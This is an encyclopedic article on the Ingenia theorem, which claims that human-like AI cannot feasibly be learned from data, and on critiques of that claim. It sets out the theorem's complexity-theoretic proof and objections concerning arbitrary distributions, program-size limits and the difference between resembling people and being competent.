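# Critiques of the Ingenia theorem and the intractability argument against learned AGI

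## What the Ingenia theorem states and how it is proved

The Ingenia theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present it as a proof that no feasible method can produce human-like artificial intelligence by learning from examples of human behaviour. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, appeared online in the journal Computational Brain & Behavior on 27 September 2024, after more than a year as a preprint. The theorem is named after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer in the paper who tries to build such a system under ideal conditions. Critics object that the proof covers arbitrary data and not human data, that its formal problem differs from the one engineers face, and that the same reasoning would rule out human minds.

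Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are cognitive scientists at Radboud University in Nijmegen. Their co-authors are Federico Adolfi (Ernst Strüngmann Institute, Frankfurt, and University of Bristol), Ronald de Haan (University of Amsterdam), Antonina Kolokolova (Memorial University of Newfoundland) and Patricia Rich (University of Bayreuth). The theorem takes up the first half of the paper. In the second half, the authors argue that cognitive science should use computational ideas to develop and test theories instead of trying to understand the mind by building one.

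The abstract claims that "creating systems with human(-like or -level) cognition is intrinsically computationally intractable". It adds that any AI system built in the short run is at best a "decoy", the paper's term for one that looks human-like but does not approximate human cognition. The claim is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper describes as the ability to apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems, as people do.

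The university's press release, which ScienceBlog reprinted, puts the point in terms of resources. Van Rooij gives the example of conversation, in which people effortlessly draw on something they heard a year or half a lifetime ago. Guest adds that in trying to match this by machine learning "we'd run out of natural resources long before we'd even get close". The Dutch-language trade outlet Computable reported that van Rooij considers AGI "impossible". In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way.

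### Growth, hardness and reductions

Complexity theorists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of the input, n. Polynomial growth means the time rises like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth means it rises like 2ⁿ, doubling with every unit added to the input.

| Input size n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
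| 300 | 90,000 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to run the exponential method at n = 100. At n = 300, the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which the University of Salzburg lecture *What is Intelligence?* puts at about 10⁸⁰. Faster hardware barely helps, since doubling the computer's speed only lets it handle an input one unit longer in the same time.

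A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, and intractable if none does. For many important problems, nobody can prove intractability, so theorists compare them with NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed setting takes little time, but finding one may mean trying up to 2ⁿ settings for a formula with n variables. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would solve every problem in NP quickly, and P (the class of problems with polynomial-time methods) would then equal NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, though no one has proved it.

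Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction. Reducing problem X to problem Y means showing that a fast method for Y would give a fast method for X, so if X is hard, Y must be hard too. The proof therefore translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one, a direction that is easy to get backwards.

Hardness of this kind concerns the worst case: every fast method fails on some inputs, but a given input may still be easy. For example, satisfiability is NP-hard, but a formula without "not" can always be satisfied by setting every variable to true.

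### The problem AI-by-Learning

Dr. Ingenia can draw as many samples of human behaviour as time allows. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a human displayed in it. The pairs come from a distribution D, which gives the probability of each pair. In the thought experiment D is human behaviour, while in the proof it can be any source of data, and the first objection rests on this double use. The task is to find a program that behaves approximately like D. Van Rooij and colleagues grant computationalism, the thesis that cognition is a form of computation, so at least one suitable program exists, namely whatever people run.

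They encode each situation as a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be, and each behaviour as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and for each situation s, B_s is the set of appropriate ones, meaning those a human might display in s. Dr. Ingenia writes candidate programs in some programming language, and K is the length of the longest program that fits in the available memory. The language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines. It may also be restricted to programs that run in polynomial time, so that any hardness lies in finding the program and not in running it.

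The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, is then as follows. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K, for an algorithm A, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D.

The left side is the probability that A picks an appropriate behaviour. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the share of all behaviours that are appropriate, and so the score from picking at random. The authors assume it is fixed for simplicity. A must beat that score by at least ε(n), and the learning method must produce such an A with probability at least δ(n), since an unlucky sample can spoil any single attempt. Both ε(n) and δ(n) need only be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large.

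Suppose behaviours are nine bits long, so there are 512 of them, and eight are appropriate in each situation. Random choice succeeds about 1.6% of the time. With n = 100 and both margins set at 1/n, a program that succeeds 2.6% of the time is good enough, and the learning method only has to find such a program in one attempt out of a hundred.

The bar is low on purpose. The authors list five idealisations in Dr. Ingenia's favour:

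- (a) Dr. Ingenia can sample human behaviour at random and without bias.
- (b) The data contain no noise, errors or irrelevant material.
- (c) Any method of producing the program is allowed, including machine learning methods that nobody has invented yet.
- (d) It is enough to produce, with a probability slightly above chance, a program that matches human behaviour slightly better than chance.
- (e) A program that meets this standard is guaranteed to exist.

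Real engineers have none of these advantages. They train models on text scraped from the internet, often without knowing who produced it or what situation prompted it. The paper therefore treats the difficulty of AI-by-Learning as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, an inference critics dispute.

### Perfect-vs-Chance and Hirahara's result

For the reduction the authors need a problem whose hardness someone has already proved. They use one they call Perfect-vs-Chance, and they say openly that it is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection to human cognition. Its input is a whole number k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a label of a single bit. The input also comes with a promise that one of two cases holds:

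1. Some efficient program of size at most k predicts the label perfectly.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts the label with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to decide which case holds. The constant δ is unrelated to the δ(n) of AI-by-Learning. If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the excess over one half is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so in the second case no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. In the critique *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto transcribes the bound as 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ. This bound is tighter than the original, and the known hardness proof does not cover it, but the error does not affect Guerzhoy's objection.

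Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard, even though they are very far apart. The result settled a question that Ker-I Ko had raised in 1991, when Ko also showed that a very wide family of standard proof techniques could not settle it.

Hirahara's construction starts with a rule, built only from "and" and "or", that says which groups of people may jointly learn a secret. Deciding whether any small group satisfies the rule is NP-hard, even approximately. Hirahara gives each person a long random key and uses the rule to generate data. Each example hides a random bit, which serves as its label. A secret-sharing scheme splits the bit into shares, one per person, so that any group satisfying the rule can rebuild the bit and any other group learns nothing about it. The string x contains these shares, each scrambled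 so that reading it requires its owner's key.

A program can predict the label only if it contains enough keys, and each key makes the program longer. If a small group satisfies the rule, a short program that stores that group's keys predicts perfectly. If no small group does, a short program can't hold enough keys to predict the label better than chance. A fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore also quickly answer the original question about groups, and so solve every problem in NP quickly.

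The hardness result depends heavily on the size limit. In the perfect case, the label is a linear function of the input (whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even). Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, then quickly finds some program that fits the data. But deciding whether a short program would fit is NP-hard.

Because the construction uses random choices, the conclusion that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable also depends on the assumption that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, solves every problem in NP. This assumption is formally slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and theorists widely believe it too.

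### The reduction

The proof of the Ingenia theorem is by contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, then show how to use M to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

The reduction takes any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and presents its data to M as if they were human behaviour. The strings x stand for situations and the labels y for behaviours. Only two behaviours are possible, 0 and 1, and one of them is right, so chance level is one half. With the memory limit K set to k, M runs and returns a program A.

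Next, the algorithm tests A on fresh samples that M did not use and counts how often A gives the right label. It repeats the whole procedure many times and keeps the program with the highest score, A*. If A* is right noticeably more than half the time, the algorithm outputs that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, it outputs that none does.

In the first case, a perfect program of size at most k exists, so M must succeed with probability at least δ(n) on each run. Repeated runs make at least one success nearly certain. For example, if M has a 1% chance of success per run, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. Distinguishing a program that beats chance by ε(n) from random guessing takes on the order of 1/ε(n)² test samples. Since δ(n) and ε(n) never fall below some 1/nᵈ, the numbers of runs and samples both stay polynomial, which is why the definition of AI-by-Learning requires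 non-negligible margins.

In the second case M cannot succeed, whatever it returns, because its output has size at most k and no program of that size beats chance noticeably. A* could score high only by luck in testing, which enough fresh samples make very unlikely.

Either way the answer is right with high probability, so a fast M would give a fast randomised method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's result, together with the assumption behind it, rules out such a method. So no fast M exists, and AI-by-Learning is intractable.

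### From the theorem to the claim about AGI

The authors then argue that every system engineers have built came from either a fast method or a slow one that someone stopped early, and that neither can solve an intractable problem. They conclude that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard and are "wrong in exponentially many situations", however impressive they look, and that sufficiently rigorous tests will show that they differ from people.

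They extend this to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each already operates over an unbounded range of situations. Building a mind piece by piece would not help either, since a way to make the pieces quickly and join them quickly would be a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem excludes. In their later article, van Rooij and Guest state the scope more narrowly, saying that AI systems cannot predict human performance in a domain-general sense, though they may mimic it on well-circumscribed tasks.

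The paper does not lay out its argument in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. The formal problem AI-by-Learning is no harder than the real problem of building human-like AI from human data, because every idealisation makes Dr. Ingenia's task easier.
2. AI-by-Learning is intractable. This is the Ingenia theorem.
3. Nobody can solve an intractable problem at the scale of human situations, because the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complex.
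4. Therefore AGI by machine learning is not feasible within the next few decades, and the systems that exist now are decoys.

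## The objection that human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026) first appeared as a preprint in November 2024, weeks after the Ingenia theorem, and was later published in Computational Brain & Behavior, the journal that had published the theorem. Michael Guerzhoy argues that the theorem proves something other than its headline claim. In his account, the proof shows that learning systems cannot learn certain functions from which a fast program can draw examples, but it does not show that human-level language is one of them.

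Premise by premise, the objection runs:

1. The claim about AGI concerns one distribution, the situations people meet and the behaviours they show in them.
2. The proof concerns a learning method that must succeed on every polynomial-time sampleable distribution, meaning any source of data from which a fast program can draw examples.
3. A problem can be hard in general while many particular cases of it are easy.
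4. Nothing in the proof shows that the human distribution is one of the hard cases.
5. So the proof does not show that learning from human behaviour is intractable.

### Where D changes meaning

In van Rooij and colleagues' informal description of AI-by-Learning, the distribution D "captures possible behaviours b that humans may display", and the task is to find an algorithm whose outputs are human-like. The formal version requires only a number K and "a way of sampling from a distribution". It does not mention humans, so any source of suitably encoded pairs qualifies.

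The proof depends on this wider reading because it runs the learning method M on the data of an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance instance. In Hirahara's hard instances, those data are scrambled shares of a secret bit. If M works on anything a fast program can generate, it must also work on scrambled shares, and the contradiction follows. But if M is guaranteed to work only on human behaviour, it may return a useless program when given scrambled shares, and then there is no contradiction. The paper's appendix explicitly adopts the wider reading by requiring M to succeed regardless of the distribution.

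The theorem is therefore sound for the formal problem as written, which lets D be any distribution, but that result implies nothing specific about people. To bear on AGI, the theorem would have to hold when D is human behaviour, and the paper does not prove that it does.

The objection leaves intact a general result about learning. For every fast learning method, there are data sources that a short program can predict perfectly, yet the method fails to find a program within the size limit that predicts them noticeably better than chance. Computer scientists had known results of this kind for decades. In the 1980s, cryptographers showed how to build pseudorandom functions, which anyone with a short secret key can compute quickly. Under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can tell their outputs from coin flips without the key, so no fast learner can predict them even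 slightly better than chance.

Hirahara's version replaces the cryptographic assumption with a weaker one about NP, but it depends on the size limit. Without that limit, Gaussian elimination would quickly succeed, so Guerzhoy's description of the functions as "not learnable" slightly overstates the theorem.

### Putting other data in place of human behaviour

Guerzhoy tests the proof by substitution. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have labelled by what they show, and its best-known version has 1,000 categories. Let the photographs play the part of situations and the labels the part of behaviours, so that random guessing succeeds 0.1% of the time. The argument then goes:

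1. Suppose that a fast method M learns to label ImageNet photographs noticeably better than chance.
2. Take an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its data to M as if the strings were photographs and the bits were labels.
3. Test the programs that M returns and decide between the two cases, as in the original proof.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible.
5. So no fast method can learn to label ImageNet photographs noticeably better than chance.

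The conclusion is false. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network whose five best guesses included the right label for about 85% of the test photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues cite this network as an example of how large AI models can be. The mistake is in the second step, because M's success with photographs doesn't show that it would succeed with scrambled secrets. The same is true of a method that succeeds with human behaviour.

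His other example, which is even simpler, is sorting greyscale images by whether their average brightness is below 128, where each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A program can do this by averaging the pixel values and comparing the result with 128. Simple statistical methods can learn the rule from examples, because it depends only on a weighted sum of the pixels. Yet the five steps apply unchanged, with "dark" and "bright" as the labels.

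The brightness task also stays easy at every image size, since doubling the number of pixels roughly doubles the work of computing the average. Intractability concerns how the required computation grows with n, so a defender of the theorem could respond to the ImageNet example by saying that engineers have only handled photographs of modest size. That response doesn't work for the brightness task.

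A defender could also say that both tasks are too narrow to count. Van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks. But no step of the proof uses the breadth of human cognition. The reduction needs only strings of n bits and two possible behaviours, and ImageNet provides both. If the narrowness of a task can exempt it from the theorem, then some kinds of structure in data make learning feasible, and Van Rooij and Guest would have to show that human behaviour has no such structure. They would also have to reconcile the exemption with their claim that the result covers perception.

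### Easy cases of a hard problem

Guerzhoy compares the situation with satisfiability (SAT), the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. In one family of formulas, 2-SAT, every condition has the form "a or b", where a and b are variables or their negations. Each condition implies that if a is false then b must be true, and if b is false then a must be true. A program can follow the chains of implications and check whether there is any variable for which true implies false and false implies true. If there is, the formula can't be made true, and otherwise it can. The time needed grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

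2-SAT is easy to solve, even though it is a special case of SAT, which is NP-hard. With three variables per condition instead of two, the problem is NP-hard again. The only way to find out whether a given family of problems is easy is to study that family, and the Ingenia proof includes no such study of human behaviour.

The online post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the point more broadly. It dismisses complexity theory as a practical guide to AI on the grounds that the field's results mainly concern "deterministic, fully general solutions to parameterized problems". "Fully general" fits the Ingenia theorem, but "deterministic" does not, since the theorem also covers randomised methods, including ones that rarely succeed.

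Complexity theory cannot easily classify a single distribution as hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that people run some program and that a suitable program fits in memory. A method that ignores the data and prints that program would be correct and extremely fast for the human distribution. An engineer could not use it, because nobody knows what to print, but complexity theory measures how long a method runs, not how hard it is to discover. A meaningful hardness result therefore needs a family of distributions, any of which might be the human one, and a proof that no fast method handles them all. The Ingenia theorem uses the family of all sampleable distributions, but a theorem about people would need a family that reflects something known about people.

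None of this shows that human behaviour is easy to learn. SAT has hard families of instances as well as easy ones. Guerzhoy does not claim that learning the human distribution is tractable, and he doubts that anyone is close to a proof either way. If someone builds a system with human-level language, he expects that to happen before anyone proves it is possible.

### Is human behaviour "almost" arbitrary?

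One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour varies so much, across such varied situations, that it is almost an arbitrary distribution. Guerzhoy answers that a proof would first need a precise definition of "human-like". In his workshop paper, he calls human-level language "inherently difficult to formalize", and behaviour in general is surely no easier to formalize.

The SAT example shows why "almost" is not good enough, since going from three variables per condition to two turns an NP-hard problem into an easy one. To carry the result over to people, the reduction would have to turn any hard instance into a plausible record of what some possible population of humans does, so that predicting their behaviour solves the instance. Similar proofs exist for other restricted problems, so one can't be ruled out here in advance. But it would require stating which populations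 are possible, and the paper that presents the theorem does not attempt this.

### People can execute any algorithm

A more interesting repair builds on van Rooij and colleagues' remark in the original paper that cognition is generally assumed to be Turing-complete, meaning that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. Some algorithms produce outputs that no feasible method can learn to predict. People can execute those algorithms, so some human behaviour is unlearnable, and a system that cannot learn it is not fully human-like.

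Guerzhoy says the argument fails for what people do in their heads, because they have limited working memory and cannot carry out arbitrary algorithms unaided. Pen and paper remove much of that limit, and people can then produce unpredictable behaviour quite easily. His example is the one-time pad, an encryption method in which the sender takes a fresh random bit from a secret key for each bit of the message and flips the message bit if the key bit is 1. The message 1011 with the key 0110 becomes 1101. Because the key is random, every four-bit result is equally likely, so nobody without the key can predict the result better than chance, however long they compute.

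Failing to predict the result hardly counts against AI, since other people cannot predict it either and nobody thinks less of their intelligence for it. Someone who has the key can produce the right answer with a trivial program. The formal definition of AI-by-Learning also supports this conclusion, because a behaviour is appropriate under it if a human might display that behaviour in the situation. A person with an unknown random key might write down any string, so a machine that wrote random bits would do as well as anyone could.

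The same applies to the scrambled shares in Hirahara's construction. The data are hard to learn only when the keys stay hidden. If someone gives a person the keys and the instructions, both are part of the situation, and a machine that can follow instructions can do the same calculation.

Even if some hidden calculation did defeat every learner, it would have to be common to matter, because AI-by-Learning scores a program on its average over situations. If one situation in a million involves a person working through a cipher by hand, a program that gets all of these wrong loses at most a millionth of the possible score. The low bar for success, chosen to make the theorem stronger, weakens this repair because a program can fail in rare situations and still pass.

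Guerzhoy argues that restricting the claim to the hard part of human behaviour would require defining that part, which is itself a barrier. A definition that is too broad would include easy behaviour, which may be enough for a program to pass the bar. If the definition covers only ciphers and similar tasks, the theorem applies only to those tasks, and a program could fail at them while being human-like in everything else.

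### Inductive bias

Guerzhoy's remaining barrier concerns the learner's inductive bias, the set of built-in preferences that makes every learning method generalise well on some kinds of data and badly on others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. These assumptions suit photographs, but if someone rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same random order, the network would lose most of its advantage, even though the labels would in principle be as predictable as before.

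The best reason to think a proof could leave all this out comes from the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s. According to one of them, explained in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), every learner does equally well on average if all learning problems are equally likely. For example, there are four strings of two bits, and so 16 ways to label them with 0 or 1. Once a learner has seen the labels of three strings, two of the 16 labellings remain possible, and they give the fourth string different labels. If all labellings are equally likely, either guess has a 50% chance of being right, so no bias is better than any other.

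In practice, labellings are not equally likely. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label every 10-bit string with 0 or 1, and fewer than 2¹⁰¹ of them can be described in 100 bits or less, so nearly all of them have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* reports that real-world datasets, by contrast, are highly compressible, and that language models prefer simple sequences even before training. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) takes the no free lunch theorems to rule out learning without an inductive bias, but treats it as an empirical fact that "life and machines alike are often able to learn well".

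However, compressibility does not refute the Ingenia theorem. In the perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance, a short program predicts every label, so the labels are compressible, but the program is hard to find. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help a learner that cannot find them in time. The learner would benefit from a bias towards the particular kinds of simplicity that human behaviour has, just as convolutional networks are suited to photographs.

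Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that they have not ignored bias, because Dr. Ingenia may use any method, with any bias. That is true, but the theorem implies only that each fast method fails on some distribution. It does not imply that every fast method fails on the same distribution, such as the human one, so a method that fails badly on scrambled secrets may still do very well on human behaviour.

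Bias is also relevant to how much data learning takes. Guerzhoy reads the Ingenia paper as implicitly arguing that language models need exponentially many examples, as n-gram models do. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each word added. The paper does state that scaling up would take an astronomical number of samples as well as time. For the data in the paper's own proof, the claim about samples is wrong. Suppose that some program of a million bits predicts the labels perfectly. A standard calculation shows that about seven million examples are enough to make it 99% certain that any program of that size which fits them all is right at least 90% of the time. Collecting that many examples is feasible, so the obstacle is the search through some 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidate programs. An inductive bias that suits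 the data can make such a search much shorter.

### What the authors have said

In 2023, while the paper was still a preprint, van Rooij remarked that the proof allows only distributions that can be sampled efficiently. This restriction is reasonable, because if cognition is a feasible computation, then human behaviour is presumably sampleable. But it excludes very little. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes sampleable distributions as a far wider range than computable ones, for which a program can also work out how probable a given outcome is. For example, a program can easily multiply two large random primes and print the product, but judging whether a given number could have come from that process seems to require factoring it. The restriction allows hard cases, such as Hirahara's scrambled secrets, as well as easy ones, such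 as brightness labels, and does not establish which kind human behaviour is.

The authors do not appear to have published a direct reply to Guerzhoy as of early December 2026. The later article by van Rooij and Guest does not cite him, though its wording became more cautious between versions. In the preprint, they write that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour "in any reliable way". In the version published online on 16 June 2026, this became "cannot realistically" and "in any reliable domain-general way". The new wording allows for systems that succeed at particular tasks, such as labelling photographs. It does not supply the missing premise, since domain-general human behaviour is still one distribution among many, and the article bases its claim about that behaviour on the same theorem.

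## The objection that the formal problem is not the one AGI must solve

The theorem bears on AGI only if the formal problem AI-by-Learning is no harder than the task real engineers face. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a "reliable lower-bound" on the work of building human-like AI. Critics reply that the formal problem is easier than the real one in some respects and harder in others, and that it measures something other than general intelligence. In steps:

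1. The intractability of AI-by-Learning carries over to AGI only if any method that could build an AGI could also solve AI-by-Learning.
2. AI-by-Learning has cleaner data and a lower bar than the real task, but it also demands success on every sampleable distribution, with a program of limited size.
3. A method could therefore build an AGI without being able to solve AI-by-Learning.
4. AI-by-Learning also rewards resemblance to people, and a system could be generally competent without resembling them.
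5. So the intractability of AI-by-Learning does not show that AGI is intractable.

### Easing some conditions and tightening others

The argument is that if Dr. Ingenia fails even under ideal conditions, engineers with messy data and far higher ambitions must fail too. This would be right if the idealisations were the only differences between the two tasks.

Guerzhoy answers that they are not, because the proof also requires the learner to succeed on every sampleable distribution. He argues that the proof makes Ingenia's problem easier in some ways but does not rule out that it is harder in others, so "the result is not a real bound". Similarly, an exam might allow any book and require a mark just above guessing, but also require candidates to pass every subject, including subjects the examiner invents to defeat them. Every candidate would fail, even though some might be excellent at a particular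 subject, such as French.

The authors also make a more modest argument, against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls success certain must prove that a feasible procedure exists and that they have it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But the paper's abstract claims to prove that engineers will fail, and the lack of a proof that they will succeed does not establish that.

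### A bar that constant answers can clear

Suppose every situation has exactly one appropriate answer, "yes" or "no", and "yes" is appropriate in 60% of situations. Random choice succeeds half the time. A program that always answers "yes" succeeds 60% of the time, so it beats chance by 10 percentage points. This margin is non-negligible because it stays the same however complex the situations become. A learning method can find this program by taking 100 samples and picking the more common answer, which will be "yes" about 97% of the time.

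The formal definition allows such a program, since a logical circuit that always outputs 1 is still a circuit.

Longer replies lower the bar further. Suppose each behaviour is a string of 12 characters at eight bits each, which gives 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible behaviours. Even if a billion billion of them were appropriate in every situation, random choice would succeed about once in 80 billion tries. "I don't know" has 12 characters, and people might say it in reply to a great many questions. If it is appropriate in just 1% of situations, a program that always prints it clears the bar. The paper's claim that existing systems "fail to meet the low standard" of the theorem therefore can't be right for ordinary conversation.

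Beating chance is hard only if no pattern that a fast method could find helps it predict the answer. Hirahara's data are designed this way, so a constant answer scores 50% and a program without the right keys can do no better. Human behaviour would be hard to predict in this sense only if nothing a fast method could detect about a situation, such as whether someone has just said hello, helped it guess what people do next.

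The low bar is also harder to clear than it seems when the learner must handle every distribution. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), the computer scientist Robert Schapire showed how to turn a method that slightly beats chance on every distribution into one that is almost always right. The conversion runs the method repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier programs got wrong, then combines the resulting programs. The combined program is longer than its parts, so Schapire's result doesn't apply directly under the size limit in AI-by-Learning. But it explains why beating chance on every distribution, which is close to learning everything, is so much harder than beating chance on human behaviour, which a program that says "I don't know" can do.

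### Growth without limit and cost at a fixed size

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that learning may be feasible for trivially simple situations, but write that scaling up to real-world complexity "will necessarily consume an astronomical amount of resources". NP-hardness does not imply this, because it concerns how running time grows as n increases without limit, not how long any particular n takes. Guerzhoy does not raise this point, which follows from the definition of NP-hardness.

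If P and NP differ, the time needed for an NP-hard problem eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but it need not grow like 2ⁿ. For example, 2^√n also outgrows every fixed power, but it is only 1,024 steps at n = 100.

Reductions widen the gap, because they usually turn a small hard problem into a much longer one. In Hirahara's construction, the string x contains a key of random bits and a scrambled share for each person. With 100 people, one-bit shares and the key length that Hirahara suggests in outlining the proof, each key has 40,000 bits and x has about four million. If the original question about groups takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 100 people, learning takes an astronomical time for situations of four million bits. But a situation of 300 bits has room for only four people, and a computer can check all 16 possible groups instantly.

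Four million bits is half a megabyte, and a person's situation, including everything they see and remember, may well contain more. So this gap does not show that human behaviour can be learned with little computation, but it does mean that van Rooij and Guest's comparison with the lifetime of the sun needs a concrete estimate, which NP-hardness alone cannot provide.

### The limit on the program's size

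In the proof, the limit K is the size of the short program whose existence is in question. Engineers are not bound by such a limit. They do not know the length of the shortest program that would behave like a person, and they can use a model a thousand times longer if they have the memory. Guerzhoy also does not discuss this difference, and how much the difference matters depends on what Hirahara's theorem allows.

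Hirahara proves somewhat more than the Ingenia proof uses. The problem stays NP-hard if, in the second case, even programs n^ε times as long as the limit do no better than chance. But ε is 1/(log log n)^c, where c is an unspecified constant, so the factor n^ε grows very slowly. If c is 2, the factor is about two for situations of a million bits and below five for situations of 10³⁰ bits. A learner allowed to return a program twice as long as necessary could therefore still face an intractable problem.

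The same data become easy to learn if the program is allowed to be much longer. In the example with 100 people, suppose that ten of them can rebuild the secret. The short program stores ten keys, which take up about 400,000 bits. Gaussian elimination, which ignores the length limit, finds a rule with one coefficient for each of the four million input bits. This rule is about ten times as long as the short program and predicts every label. Finding it takes a little over four million examples and roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ steps, or about a minute on a computer that does a billion billion steps a second.

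The authors note that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory and so work with a larger limit K′. They add that engineers who expect to reach AGI implicitly assume their approach will work for larger and larger limits. But raising the limit while the data stay the same can make a hard learning problem easy, as it does here.

Work in cryptography partly repairs the intractability argument. *Witness Encryption and NP-Hardness of Learning* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2025) studies learners that may return any program of feasible size, however much longer than the shortest one. Nobody has proved that this kind of learning is NP-hard for ordinary logical circuits. Goldberg and Kabanets prove it for programs that can jump directly to any part of a long input. They consider it likely in general because it would follow from witness encryption, a way to lock a message so that only someone with the solution to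 a given puzzle can read it.

Witness encryption becomes a learning problem when many random bits are locked with the same puzzle. Each locked message is an example, and the bit inside is its label. If the puzzle has a solution, a short program containing it predicts every label, but otherwise no program of feasible size does noticeably better than chance. A fast learner would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. Cryptographers have candidate schemes for witness encryption but no unconditional proof that it is possible.

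The size limit is a weakness of the Ingenia theorem as stated, but stronger assumptions can remove it. The repaired result would still concern data that someone had deliberately made hard to learn from. In their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note that restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions than learning from all efficiently sampleable data.

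### Resembling people and being competent

Guerzhoy's complaint that nobody has defined "human-like" leads to another mismatch between the formal problem and AGI. If asked to multiply two twenty-digit numbers within five seconds, people might shrug or guess, but practically nobody would give the right answer. AI-by-Learning accepts only what a human might do, so a program that answers correctly fails and one that shrugs passes. Yet the paper describes AGI as the ability to solve arbitrary new problems, which is a matter of competence. Its phrase "human(-like or -level)" covers both human-like behavior and human-level competence, but the theorem addresses only human-like behavior.

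A reader made the same distinction in an online discussion of the paper, arguing that the paper had shown the difficulty of learning to be human-like, not of achieving AGI. Another reader disagreed because the proof covers every learning method and the paper uses a fixed definition of general intelligence. The proof does cover every method, but the formal problem still scores those methods on whether their output is something a person might do.

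In 2024, in mpweiher's Hacker News thread *AGI is far from inevitable*, several commenters argued from what neural networks can do. Gehinnn was sceptical that AGI would come soon but pointed out that language models already solve problems that people thought extremely difficult ten years earlier. Another commenter, falcor84, appealed to the universal approximation theorem, which implies that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. In reply, gizmo686 said that the theorem proves that a suitable network exists but does not provide a way to find it. This point supports van Rooij and colleagues, whose argument is also about finding the program.

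The strongest recent evidence about AI systems concerns competence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported lengths of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A model gets the same score whether or not it works the way a person would. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the same month, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, partly because the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A system could overcome these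 failures of quality without becoming more human-like. Even if the theorem applied to human data, it would not limit what either organisation measured.

### The reply that current systems are decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues know that their conclusion seems to conflict with everyday experience of AI. They answer that systems look human-like in lenient tests but not in rigorous ones, citing studies of speech recognition and of how language models handle less frequent aspects of language. They expect claims of human-likeness and debunkings to keep alternating until the field accepts that the problem is intractable. On Hacker News, godelski similarly argued that a well-made mechanical duck would convince many people but still be different inside.

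Van Rooij and Guest restated the reply for psychologists in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in June 2026. They write that decoys are "not hard to unmask" with careful tests or even common-sense probes. They also argue that existing computational models of cognition are either tractable but limited in the inputs they accept, or domain-general but intractable. In a Radboud University news release about the article, van Rooij warns researchers not to treat AI as a "cheat code".

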